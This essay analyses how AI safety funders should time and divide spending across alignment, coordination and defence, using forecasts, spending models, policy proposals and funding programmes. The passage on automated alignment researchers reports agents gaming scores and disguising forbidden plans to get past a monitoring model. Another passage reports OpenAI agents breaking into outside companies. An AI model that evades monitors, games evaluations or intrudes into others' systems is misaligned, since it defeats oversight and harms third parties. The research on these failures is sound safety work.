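Forecasts made in 2026 differ by about 20 years. Kokotajlo's forecast gives even odds of superintelligence by the end of 2030. In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey the Forecasting Research Institute ran that spring, reports an expert median of 2050, assuming that AGI arrives this century. The institute's definition of AGI is demanding, because the AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is underestimating progress.

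These events are the best available stand-ins for the deadline *D*, though none matches it exactly. The table gives the chance that a route finishes in time if work starts at the end of 2026, followed by the chance if it starts two years later, assuming that the chance of the deadline arriving is the same every year and that each forecast's median is correct.

| Lead time | Median 2030 | Median 2032 | Median 2050 |
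|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 84%, 59% | 89%, 71% | 97%, 92% |
| 4 years | 50%, 35% | 63%, 50% | 89%, 84% |
| 8 years | 25%, 18% | 40%, 31% | 79%, 75% |
| 17 years | 5%, 4% | 14%, 11% | 61%, 58% |

The second figure in each pair is *q*, the chance that a late start finishes in time. For a four-year route, *q* ranges from 35 to 84 per cent, depending on the forecast. An early start can also miss the deadline, so the funder should look at the gap between the two figures. In the earlier worked example, a seed of 10 units was worth buying only if starting early raised the chance of finishing in time by at least 17 percentage points. Here only the one-year project reaches that threshold, and only under the two forecasts with the shortest timelines.

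If the payoff is 1,000 units instead of 400, the gain the seed needs falls to about 6 points. Every route with a lead time of up to eight years then meets that threshold on the forecasts for 2030 and 2032, and none meets it on the forecast for 2050.

The 17-year route, which takes as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention did, fails on all three. It is also the only route that gains most from an early start when AGI is forecast to be far off. Anyone who expects AGI around 2030 should therefore want a faster form of coordination, while someone who expects it around 2050 has time to learn more before starting a full treaty.

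A constant yearly chance puts a lot of probability on the next few years. If the forecast were instead bunched around its median, routes that finish near that date would gain the most, as in the earlier table. The calculation also assumes that a funder who waits learns whether the route is viable without spending anything, which favours waiting.

The newer dates also change Cotton-Barratt's result. His early period ended in 2035, and the Metaculus forecast puts more than half the probability before then. Early arrival is then at least as likely as late arrival, which raises the first ratio from 0.22 to at least 1. With his other inputs unchanged, work aimed at early worlds is at least 15 times as valuable as work aimed at late ones. Those inputs have surely changed, since far more people now work on AI safety, but the newer dates clearly shift the result toward early worlds.

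### How fast should a funder spend?

Other models calculate what share of its capital a funder should spend each year while investing the rest. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, Michael Dickens treats all donors as one community that decides once a decade how much safety research to buy. In the model, some unknown amount of research will make AGI safe, and everybody dies if the donors have bought less than that when AGI arrives. If they have bought enough, they spend their remaining money on other good things.

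If the median arrival date for AGI is 2050, the best plan is to spend nothing while AGI is very unlikely, raise spending to about 3 per cent of capital a year as the date approaches, and cut it afterwards. If the median is ten years away, the best plan is to spend 5 per cent a year in the first decade. If it is a century away, the best plan is to spend nothing for 50 years. These rates are low partly because Dickens counts leftover money as valuable. In an earlier draft he did not, and the best plan was to spend much more, in some cases the entire remaining budget.

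Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a more detailed model with about 40 adjustable inputs. A single funder divides its spending between research and influence over AI developers, and saves what it doesn't spend. In their best-guess version, the stock of research *R* changes each year by

*x*^0.3 − 0.03*R*,

where *x* is the spending on research. Doubling the spending therefore buys only 23 per cent more progress, and 3 per cent of past research becomes obsolete every year. Influence fades much faster, with a half-life of under three years, and gets more expensive as competitors arrive. The two stocks combine into a measure of preparedness. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again.

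The computer then searches for the spending plan with the highest chance of success, averaged over possible arrival dates. The table gives approximate yearly spending between 2022 and 2030 as a share of capital.

| Difficulty of a good outcome | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that actual spending was at most 3 per cent a year and recommended at least 5 per cent. When the problem is hard and AGI is far off, the best plan is to save, because the funder needs much more money to reach the steep part of the curve. When the problem is hard but AGI is close, saving has little value.

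The inputs are now old, and some were guesses from the start. Cook wrote that he had thought about each input for at least five minutes, and sometimes no longer. Their estimate of the movement's wealth, $32.3 billion, included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt the following month. Halving the starting money lowered the model's discounted chance of success from 0.32 to 0.22. A later version drew nearly all the inputs at random from wide ranges, and its best constant spending rate was 4 to 6 per cent. Spending more than 3 per cent looks right on most assumptions, but the case for 35 per cent depends on the assumptions in one corner of the table.

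#### Does either model include the three routes?

Dickens's model has only one kind of research, so it can't compare routes. Cook and Corlouer's model has two kinds of spending, research and influence, which partly match alignment and coordination, but it leaves out defence. In most of their scenarios, the best plan splits the money about equally between the two.

That balance depends on how well research and influence can replace each other. If they are perfect substitutes, nearly all the money goes to research, which is cheaper. If each is useless without the other, the funder must spend heavily on influence, which it has less of. In the two-route example, the choice between concentrating and spreading funding also depended on how well the routes could replace each other, so the even split mostly follows from the assumption about substitution. Influence in this model also can't delay AGI,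 although delay is the main purpose of a treaty.

Neither model includes a lag between spending money and getting research. Dickens assumes that money turns into research instantly, and Cook and Corlouer add research to the stock in the same year the money is spent. Their spending rates therefore don't account for the time that slow-maturing routes need, which is the reason for starting early considered here. Including a lag would probably make it best to spend earlier, at least on routes that can still finish in time.

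Cook and Corlouer add a warning, or "fire alarm", shortly before AGI to their model. With six months' notice, and a tenth of the money spent in those months, the model's measure of success rises by 36 per cent. The alarm also makes it better to spend more beforehand, because they assume that late money buys little research on its own and that last-minute work goes further when a field already has knowledge to build on. Early investment and a good warning system therefore make each other more valuable.

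*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines the same choice for companies that might pause to do safety research. An early pause protects more of the later development, but its lessons lose value as models change. A late pause benefits from stronger AI research assistants but leaves earlier models less protected. Learning first isn't always best. The comparison again leaves out the lag between research and its use.

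### Short timelines and large budgets

Some people argue that work aimed at short timelines has more leverage, meaning it achieves more if its timeline is correct. They reason that fewer people are preparing for AI to arrive early and that the danger is probably greater if it does. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) examines the leverage claim for worlds where AI fully automates its own research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

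The value of preventing an AI takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future that follows. If AI arrives quickly, a few people are more likely to seize power, while a slow arrival makes it more likely that an authoritarian government takes the lead. Two Forethought researchers each estimated the chances of avoiding several such failures and multiplied them together.

| Arrival of fully automated AI research | First researcher | Second researcher |
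|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The two estimates differ by a factor of three to five, but both are highest for 2035. An effort would have to cut the risk of takeover by 29 to 54 per cent more in a 2027 world than in a 2035 one to do as much good.

Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start today may meet that condition. Funders probably don't, because few projects could use tens of billions of dollars well by 2027. With more time, funders can start organisations and train people, and they might be able to hire human-level AI workers. For work that improves the future without affecting takeover risk, such as preventing coups, Forethought tentatively prefers the 2045 world.

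The researchers call their estimates rough and say the ranking could have been different had they made them on another day. Their point about funders matters more here because it conflicts with Cook and Corlouer, who found that a funder who expects AGI soon should rarely save for the case where it comes late. They differ on whether a funder can spend quickly without wasting the money. Cook and Corlouer hold the returns to spending fixed over time, but they acknowledge that funders lacked projects and staff to vet them, and that seeding could fix this. A funder who accepts Forethought's view should spend early on organisations that can absorb larger grants later.

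Sarma and colleagues similarly sort policies by their sensitivity to timelines. The case for strict near-term safety rules depends on AI arriving soon, while the case for waiting to see how it affects workers depends on it arriving late. They consider forums for international coordination worth investing in either way, so the case for inexpensive forms of coordination doesn't depend on the forecast.

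### Should slow research stop?

If AGI may be four years away, research that needs 20 years looks like a waste. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) come close to this view in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the Google DeepMind plan that the post on breadth-first plans criticised. They find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they want an "anytime" approach, with measures that engineers can apply quickly if needed. They favour methods that fit how companies already train models, such as using AI to help people judge a model's answers, along with monitoring deployed systems in case the training fails.

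In option terms, they want an option they can exercise with very little lead time. They accept that some slower approaches could give stronger theoretical guarantees but doubt that these will be ready in time. Their plan is narrower as a result. It leaves novel risks from superintelligence to future work and relies on AI abilities not jumping suddenly, so others have to invest in protection against those cases.

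Vladimir Nesov argues in a forum post, *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, that slow research keeps its value even if people never finish it. AI systems may soon do research themselves, and they will need direction. If people have developed a line of research enough to describe it clearly, they can tell an AI to continue it. Otherwise, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Nesov thinks this strengthens the case for theoretical fields, such as the study of how rational agents make decisions, more than for work with immediate uses.

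If he is right, a small early investment in theory is a better option than it looks, because it would be easy to expand. Commenters raised several objections.

- A company's leaders must choose to spend computing power on the agenda. One reply was that outsiders could use public models, but companies may keep their best models and most of their chips for themselves.
- Hours spent on theory are hours not spent on existing systems or on policy. One commenter thought that short timelines cut the value of slow research about tenfold, though he gave no calculation.
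- The AI researchers might not be trustworthy, or the early work might point them in the wrong direction.

The best of these objections is that the time could be spent on other work, but it applies less to people whose skills suit only theory. It is also weaker if a short, clear description of a research agenda is nearly as useful to an AI system as years of partial results. That leaves the question of whether a human starting point helps AI researchers at all, and a study from August 2026 gives some evidence on this.

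### What automated alignment researchers have done

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether agents built with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could find ways to train bad behaviour out of other models. They chose ten kinds of failure that public tests can already measure, including deception, flattery of the user's beliefs, and obeying harmful requests disguised as harmless ones.

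For each failure, four agents surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote a short description and submitted its code to a monitoring model. If the monitor approved, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents shared their results on a common board. They couldn't copy behaviour from a stronger model or use the test questions, and the researchers rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

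Each method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. Results were combined so that a method had to improve on every test. Scores ranged from 26 to 96 per cent across the ten failures, according to Anthropic's summary. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year of experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method for one of seven failures. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

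The comparison favours the agents. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which score well by luck. In three of the seven failures, no human idea that preserved the model's abilities scored above zero, so the agents had a low baseline to beat. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human proposals closed 20 per cent on average, but the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues accept that this isn't a direct contest, and propose that agents find promising methods for people to refine.

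A further test is more directly relevant to handing alignment work over to AI. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, had 60 hours to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet gone through most of its alignment training. It closed 65 per cent of the gap on the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. That is impressive for a weekend's work, but the test covered only behaviour that the researchers already knew how to measure.

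A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the agent reran the same method, hoping for a better score by chance, but in some it disguised a forbidden plan to get past the reviewer. Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined cheat could do worse.

#### Limits of the evidence

The study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the later title drops "reliably" and restricts the claim to well-characterised failures. An Anthropic study from that April, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), also gives reason for caution. In it, nine Claude instances looked for ways a weak model could supervise a stronger one. The Decoder reported that they beat human researchers, but that the results vanished in production.

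The agents need a good test that someone has already built. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures have no tests, and that harder failures may appear only when an AI system works on its own for days. If each trial took three days instead of 30 minutes, 150 trials shared among five agents would take 90 days. More chips would shorten this, but agents that start at the same time can't learn from one another's results. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment may improve more slowly than AI's other abilities, where feedback comes faster.

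*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) raises the deeper objection. Some alignment tasks have no clear standard of success, and human judgement of them is systematically wrong. AI researchers trained on that judgement will repeat its errors, which may be harder for people to spot than errors in human work. A company could then collect persuasive evidence that a dangerous system is safe, even if no AI was trying to deceive anyone.

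On Nesov's question, Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that began with a human idea with 30 in which the AI chose its own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. This is evidence against the view that AI researchers need human starting points, but only where they can measure their progress with a test. Bowkis and colleagues list choosing research directions among the tasks that are hard to supervise. Nesov's argument is therefore strongest where no tests exist, but so is the worry that nobody could check what the AI did with the agenda.

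For alignment, the best early investment may be in reliable tests for dangerous behaviours. An AI agent may later be able to find in a day a method that people develop by hand now, but every later researcher, human or AI, can use a reliable test.

### Which delays can AI labour remove?

AI researchers can shorten the part of a lead time spent on work, and some of the sequence in which engineers build, test and redesign, but they do much less to shorten waits for other people.

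In past emergencies, the intellectual work was often quick. The first Log4j patch and the design of Moderna's vaccine each took days, and the slow parts were installation, trials and manufacturing. Faster research by AI would help with a vaccine for an unfamiliar virus, where the design is the hard part, but it can't shorten the two months of observations a regulator needs.

Much the same is true of coordination. An AI system could draft treaty texts, write inspection manuals and help engineers find weaknesses in a sealed processor, but it can't ratify a treaty. Better analysis might persuade a leader sooner, though a rival government may well distrust analysis from the other side's AI. Companies would still have to manufacture the new chips and retire the old ones. Robots may one day speed up construction, but a safety plan for the next few years can't rely on them.

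Alignment probably gains most from AI researchers, because so much of it is research that computers can run. But long tests, and tests on models that don't exist yet, will still take time. One of Nesov's commenters gives a parallel from research on ageing, which consists largely of collecting data about very slow processes. The longer people have been collecting data when capable AI arrives, the more data it will have to work with. A safety funder could start recording now how AI agents behave over months of real use.

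Suppose AI labour that works ten times as fast becomes available in three years. One project needs five years of work that AI can speed up and one year of tests and decisions that it can't. A second project needs half a year of work that AI can speed up and five and a half years of tests and decisions that it can't.

| Project | Finishes if started now | Finishes if started in three years | Cost of waiting |
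|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly work | Year 4.2 | Year 4.5 | About 4 months |
| Mostly waiting | Year 6.0 | Year 8.55 | About 2.5 years |

Both projects take six years without AI, but starting later hardly delays the one that is mostly work. A commenter on Nesov's post advises putting off engineering-heavy projects until engineering is cheap. Coordination and the physical side of defence look more like the other project, so the prospect of AI researchers strengthens the case for starting them now, as long as they can still finish in time. For most software and much alignment research, the same prospect is a reason to hold back some money.

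The four months can still matter. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems will speed up AI development, leaving very little calendar time to notice problems and respond. If this speedup brings the deadline to year 4.4, the project that is mostly work succeeds only if it starts now, and the project that is mostly waiting fails even if it starts now.

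## What does keeping each route open involve today, and who pays for it?

Governments, companies and charities already pay for early work on alignment, coordination and defence. Few describe it as buying an option, but the same questions apply to every programme: what the money buys, what the larger follow-on effort would be, and whether the funder can stop paying.

### Coordination: the capacity to regulate

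The most developed plan is the one that Winter and Bullock call radical optionality. It means building the capacity to regulate now while holding off on heavy rules. The argument makes four assumptions:

1. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, has a real chance of arriving within ten years.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them.
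3. A technology with major military uses will need some government oversight sooner or later.
4. The capacity to provide that oversight takes years to build.

Winter and Bullock leave the defence of the first assumption to others. To support the third, they point out that even someone who thinks regulators ruined nuclear power wouldn't let private buyers own nuclear weapons. The fourth assumption is the premise about long lead times, applied to governments.

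They propose these measures:

- **Information.** Companies would publish their safety policies and send more sensitive details to a government office. Independent auditors would later check whether the policies are adequate and whether companies follow them.
- **Whistleblowers.** The law would protect employees who report a serious danger even if nobody has broken a law. California's new AI law covers only staff who work on catastrophic risks.
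- **Sharing.** Agencies and allied governments would set up secure channels, and companies could exchange safety findings without breaking antitrust law.
- **Flexible rules.** An agency, not a statute, would define which models count as "frontier". A vetoed Californian bill from 2024 covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run behind a leading model.
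- **Testing.** Congress would fund the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, and give it a basis in law.
- **Security.** The government would write voluntary standards to protect model weights from theft, and could make compliance a condition of federal contracts.
- **Hiring.** Agencies would recruit more experts than they need today and keep a reserve corps of private specialists for emergencies.
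- **State laws.** Congress would not override state AI laws until it had a federal replacement.

The essay argues that the stakes are high enough to justify almost unlimited money, effort and political capital, and it treats harm to innovation as the only downside worth worrying about. This is fairly convincing for money, since testing bodies and reporting offices are cheap by the standards of government. It is less convincing for political capital. The essay notes that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a bill for CAISI has to compete with every other bill for a place.

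The argument also depends on the chance of doing harm. A measure with a 5 per cent chance of helping is good value only if its chance of doing similar harm is well below 5 per cent. Winter and Bullock tell governments to avoid counterproductive measures, but identifying them matters more with an unlimited budget, because cost no longer rules out any bad ideas.

#### Is the cost to innovation negligible?

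Winter and Bullock say their measures would place only negligible burdens on companies. Their best evidence is a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed. By their account, it would have required about five companies to each email the government once every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes, but no company objected to the basic idea. State transparency laws mostly require documents that leading companies already publish.

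Other measures cost more. The essay concedes that audits are more burdensome than reports. In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which contains the kind of reporting duties that Winter and Bullock praise. Meta said the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the EU's AI law. The company had an interest in complaining, but its refusal suggests that not every developer considers such duties trivial.

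Security is the hardest case. Protecting model weights against a foreign intelligence service means limiting who can access them and isolating the computers that hold them, which slows researchers down. The proposed standards are voluntary, so companies can avoid this slowdown by ignoring them, but doing so leaves their weights no safer.

Regulatory capacity also changes what governments do later. Suppose skilled regulators raise the chance of a premature rule by one percentage point, and that rule would cost the economy $500 billion. The expected cost is $5 billion, far more than any AI testing body spends. But if skilled regulators also make a panicked, badly written rule two points less likely, and that rule would do the same damage, having them saves an expected $5 billion overall. Winter and Bullock and their libertarian critics disagree mostly about which effect is larger, and neither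 side has evidence that settles it.

The claim that costs are negligible therefore holds for reporting and transparency and is plausible for testing. Winter and Bullock assert it for security and flexible powers but do not show it.

#### Overreach, legitimacy and concentrated power

Winter and Bullock reply to four objections. One is that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that most of the measures they propose gather information or recruit people, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies.

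Another objection is that flexible rules weaken democracy, because an agency can change them without a vote. They accept that there is a conflict. But a government with no preparation might respond to a crisis by taking over AI development in secret, which would be much less democratic.

They take the danger of concentrated power most seriously. A government could use its capacity to entrench itself or punish opponents, so they don't propose wider emergency powers. They cite the dispute between the US Department of War and the AI company Anthropic, in which they think the government appears to have used emergency authorities to punish the company for taking a lawful position in contract negotiations. They suggest requiring officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

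If dangerous AI arrives suddenly, a government with excellent information but no emergency legal powers could be unable to act in time.

The last objection is that private regulators could do the job. Winter and Bullock answer that someone competent still has to license them and withdraw the licences of bad ones.

Their reliance on political oversight has looked less sound since June 2026. As a reader of Bullock's shorter article pointed out, the US Supreme Court ruled that the Federal Trade Commission, a main regulator of technology, is no longer independent of the president. An agency whose leaders can be fired at will by the president will find it harder to keep expert staff through a change of government. *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, the Future of Life Institute's interview with Bullock, also discusses the concern that the strategy is convenient for industry.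 This concern has some merit, since companies get light duties now while the costly rules remain only a possibility.

Governments can lose this option easily. After President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, officials eventually abandoned the reporting rule that depended on it. A statute would be harder to undo, so a bad one would also last longer.

### Coordination: the ability to slow down or stop

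Regulatory capacity in one country can't restrain developers in another. Winter and Bullock oppose an international ban, but other groups want governments to be ready to impose limits across borders.

#### MIRI's off switch

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants much stronger controls. In the 2025 report that compares four possible futures, Barnett and Scher call for an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development around the world. Governments would need to know where advanced AI chips are, inspect the data centres that hold them, watch chip factories and keep model weights from spreading. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, about a twentieth of what outsiders estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

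Some of this is a cheap way to keep the route open. Governments can track chip sales, train inspectors and write an emergency plan without slowing anyone. A US bill introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act, would require export-controlled chips to have a way to confirm their location, partly to catch smugglers.

Moving the world's chips into monitored data centres would cost owners a great deal and disrupt ordinary computing, so a government that did it would already have exercised much of the option. MIRI accepts the expense and disruption because it wants the halt soon. Someone who is unsure whether a halt will be necessary should pay for the tracking and the training, but leave the chips where they are until the evidence is stronger.

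MIRI relies on donors. At the end of 2025 it asked for $6 million in its first public fundraiser in six years.

#### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

"Pacing the Frontier", a letter that AI company employees published on 28 July 2026, makes the milder request that the US government support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories argue that companies may be close to automating AI research, which could push AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet, and they name no budget, agency or date.

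Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the letter's signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the letter. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced an early count based on rough staff numbers from LinkedIn. It put support at 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

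The letter attracted so many signatories partly because it is vague. thezvi thinks the vagueness was deliberate and right. Nate Soares of MIRI welcomes the admission that society may need to buy time but thinks the letter is too soft. He asks what good "security measures" would be against a self-improving superintelligence.

The letter's vagueness does little harm to the decision to prepare, because people with very different fears can want the same verification tools. It will matter more when governments have to decide whether to use those tools. An engineer worried about hacking and one worried about extinction would probably choose different triggers for using them, and the letter doesn't commit them to either.

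Chief executives have also begun to describe a slowdown as a way to help defence. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause model training. He later said developers may have to pace AI to give society time to "harden".

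#### Bostrom's brief, late pause

When to use those tools depends partly on how much harm delay would do. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 of them die every day, and he assumes that a safe superintelligence could cure most causes of death, so delay would mean many deaths that could have been prevented.

His simplest model gives people 40 more years of life on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Launching at once is then better than never launching unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds 97 per cent. A later model lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. The best delay is

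*t* = (1/*v*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *v*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

Here *p*₀ is the chance of catastrophe if the launch happens today, and *v* is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a safe launch are *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400. If the bracketed term is less than 1, the best delay is zero. The table shows the formula's results.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% |
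|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 1% | None | None |

A pause is worth little when research barely reduces the risk, so the value of coordination depends on progress in alignment. With a starting risk of 50 per cent that halves every year, launching today gives an average of 700 more years of life, waiting one year gives about 1,025, and the best delay gives about 1,230. The first year provides about three-fifths of the gain from the best delay, so a short pause that governments are ready to start promptly would provide most of the benefit of a longer one.

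Bostrom argues that research speeds up once developers have the finished system to study. He expects very fast progress for weeks or months, fairly fast progress for about a year, and slower gains after that. In many versions of this model the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

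He also warns that if a pause comes too early, people may refuse to pause again when it matters. Work may move to less careful countries or into military projects, and a strong enforcement body may outlive its purpose. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause on its own, because that pause ends when a rival catches up, but leads are now only a few months. He also considers a limited deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

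Bostrom's conclusion depends heavily on whose interests count, and he notes that someone who also values future generations can favour very long delays if they lower the risk of extinction. His advice to move quickly also depends on the late pause being available. If the world hurries towards superintelligence and then can't stop, it faces the extra danger without the extra research. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's timing should want verification tools ready early, because his plan would need them in the final stage, when there is least time to build them.

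#### US–China talks

That deal would need the two governments to trust each other's word at least a little. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their governments' planned emergency notification mechanism for AI was not yet operating in mid-November 2026. VOA reported that month that the two countries' leaders had agreed on human control of military AI.

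These talks take little more than officials' time, and they keep open the possibility of a much larger agreement. None of the promises so far limits how powerful an AI system either country may build, and none comes with inspections.

Either side can also end the talks suddenly. China cut several military channels with the United States in August 2022, after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan, and did not agree to restore them until November 2023. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. A funder can reduce this risk by also paying for meetings between scientists, which governments are less likely to cancel.

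### Alignment: two British programmes

Britain runs two of the largest public programmes for alignment, and their funders have changed direction on both.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries, of which reviewers shortlisted 101 and 60 won grants. New partners raised the fund to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, charities and the Canadian and Australian governments also contribute, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*.

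Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and average about £450,000, enough to fund a small team for a year or two. The funded projects vary widely. The charity LawZero is designing an AI system that judges how reliable information is and has little ability to act by itself. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying rules and incentives for AI systems, and physicists at Stanford are trying to make the results of training easier to predict.

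These are clearly seed grants, and exercising the option would mean much larger grants for the methods that worked. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced that a second round would follow, and the institute promised to open it that summer. The project's page now says, without giving a reason, that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Funding the other 41 shortlisted projects at the average grant would have cost about £18 million. Teams that lose momentum will be harder to expand later, so the lack of a second round lowers the value of the first.

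#### Safeguarded AI

The other programme, Safeguarded AI, has a budget of £59 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency that funds risky research. The programme's researchers want mathematical guarantees that an AI system will behave safely in a particular job, such as running part of a power grid. A "gatekeeper" program would check the system's plans against a model of the world before the system could act.

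ARIA first paid a handful of teams to write full proposals for the machine-learning part of this work. It then planned to give one organisation £18 million to carry out the whole research agenda, according to its *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025). Applications were due on 1 October 2025.

ARIA cancelled the award just before the deadline. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), the programme's leaders said they now expected AI companies to develop many of the necessary abilities soon anyway, based on the trend over four or five recent models. They had also thought they would more likely than not choose none of the applicants. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* gives the same reason for moving the £18 million to the remaining mathematical tools.

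ARIA let this option expire. It spent a little on proposals, learned something from events outside the programme, and kept the larger sum. It did not have to pay for what it learned because others were doing the work for commercial reasons. Commercial work of this kind is less likely on verification devices, which no company needs for its products.

ARIA's judgement could prove wrong. A company may develop the abilities but not share them, or not use them to check its own models. The money was easy to move, but the teams that spent months on proposals may not come back if ARIA changes its mind.

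The programme changed again in 2026. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme will turn its tools into open infrastructure and focus on applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. Funding originally meant for alignment may therefore help defence first. ARIA can also pause its current call for proposals or close it early, so the next stage is optional too.

### Defence: old budgets and new money

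Most defensive spending predates the worry about AI. In the 2024 financial year the US government gave about $2.8 billion to its main biodefence accounts, which pay for developing and buying vaccines and medicines and for the national stockpile. Congress kept these budgets roughly level in 2025. Exercising this option means mass-producing and distributing vaccines and medicines in an emergency.

In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 projects on messenger-RNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. The technique had produced the first two American Covid-19 vaccines and is one of the quickest ways to make a vaccine for a new virus. Officials argued that these vaccines protect poorly against upper-airway infections and moved the money to other types of vaccine. Even if they are right about flu and Covid-19, a ready technique is most valuable against a virus nobody has seen yet. Companies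 will keep some of the skills because they are also testing the technique against cancer, but fewer will practise using it against outbreaks.

US government support for cybersecurity has moved in both directions. For 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress to cut the budget of the main civilian cyber-defence agency by about $495 million, or a sixth. In August 2025, the military research agency DARPA finished a two-year contest, with $29.5 million in prizes, for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. In the final, the systems found 86 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 68 per cent, at an average cost of about $152 a task. DARPA required the finalists to publish their systems as open source, so the tools from this cheap investment remain available after its funding ends, although thousands of software owners still have to install the repairs.

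In April 2026 Anthropic began giving selected companies and open-source groups access to Claude Mythos Preview to find software flaws before attackers did. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations. The credits cost Anthropic less than their list price, and the company can end the offer at any time.

Wider resilience gets much less funding. The UK AI Security Institute funds research on what happens when AI is embedded in hospitals, banks and power grids. *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reports grants of up to £200,000 each. The institute also runs a Challenge Fund for research on AI security and misuse. The institute's *Grants* explains that it normally pays these grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones. This makes a failing project easy to stop, but small charities may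 struggle to pay staff before the money arrives.

The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, could change the scale of this route. In October 2025 it pledged $25 billion to curing diseases and making society resilient to AI, but set no date for spending it. In March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year on life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. It put Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, in charge of resilience.

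Most of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI. If AI advances quickly, the stake will probably gain value just as society needs more protection, so the foundation is well suited to funding defence. It is less suited to funding coordination, because a treaty that slowed AI could reduce the value of its shares. Other donors should therefore not count on it to pay for that route.

### Spending by route

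Nobody publishes a budget for the whole field. The figures below count only money that funders have announced for AI safety or for defence against AI, so they leave out ordinary health and cybersecurity budgets and what companies spend on their own staff. They cover different periods, and some of the money was never spent as planned.

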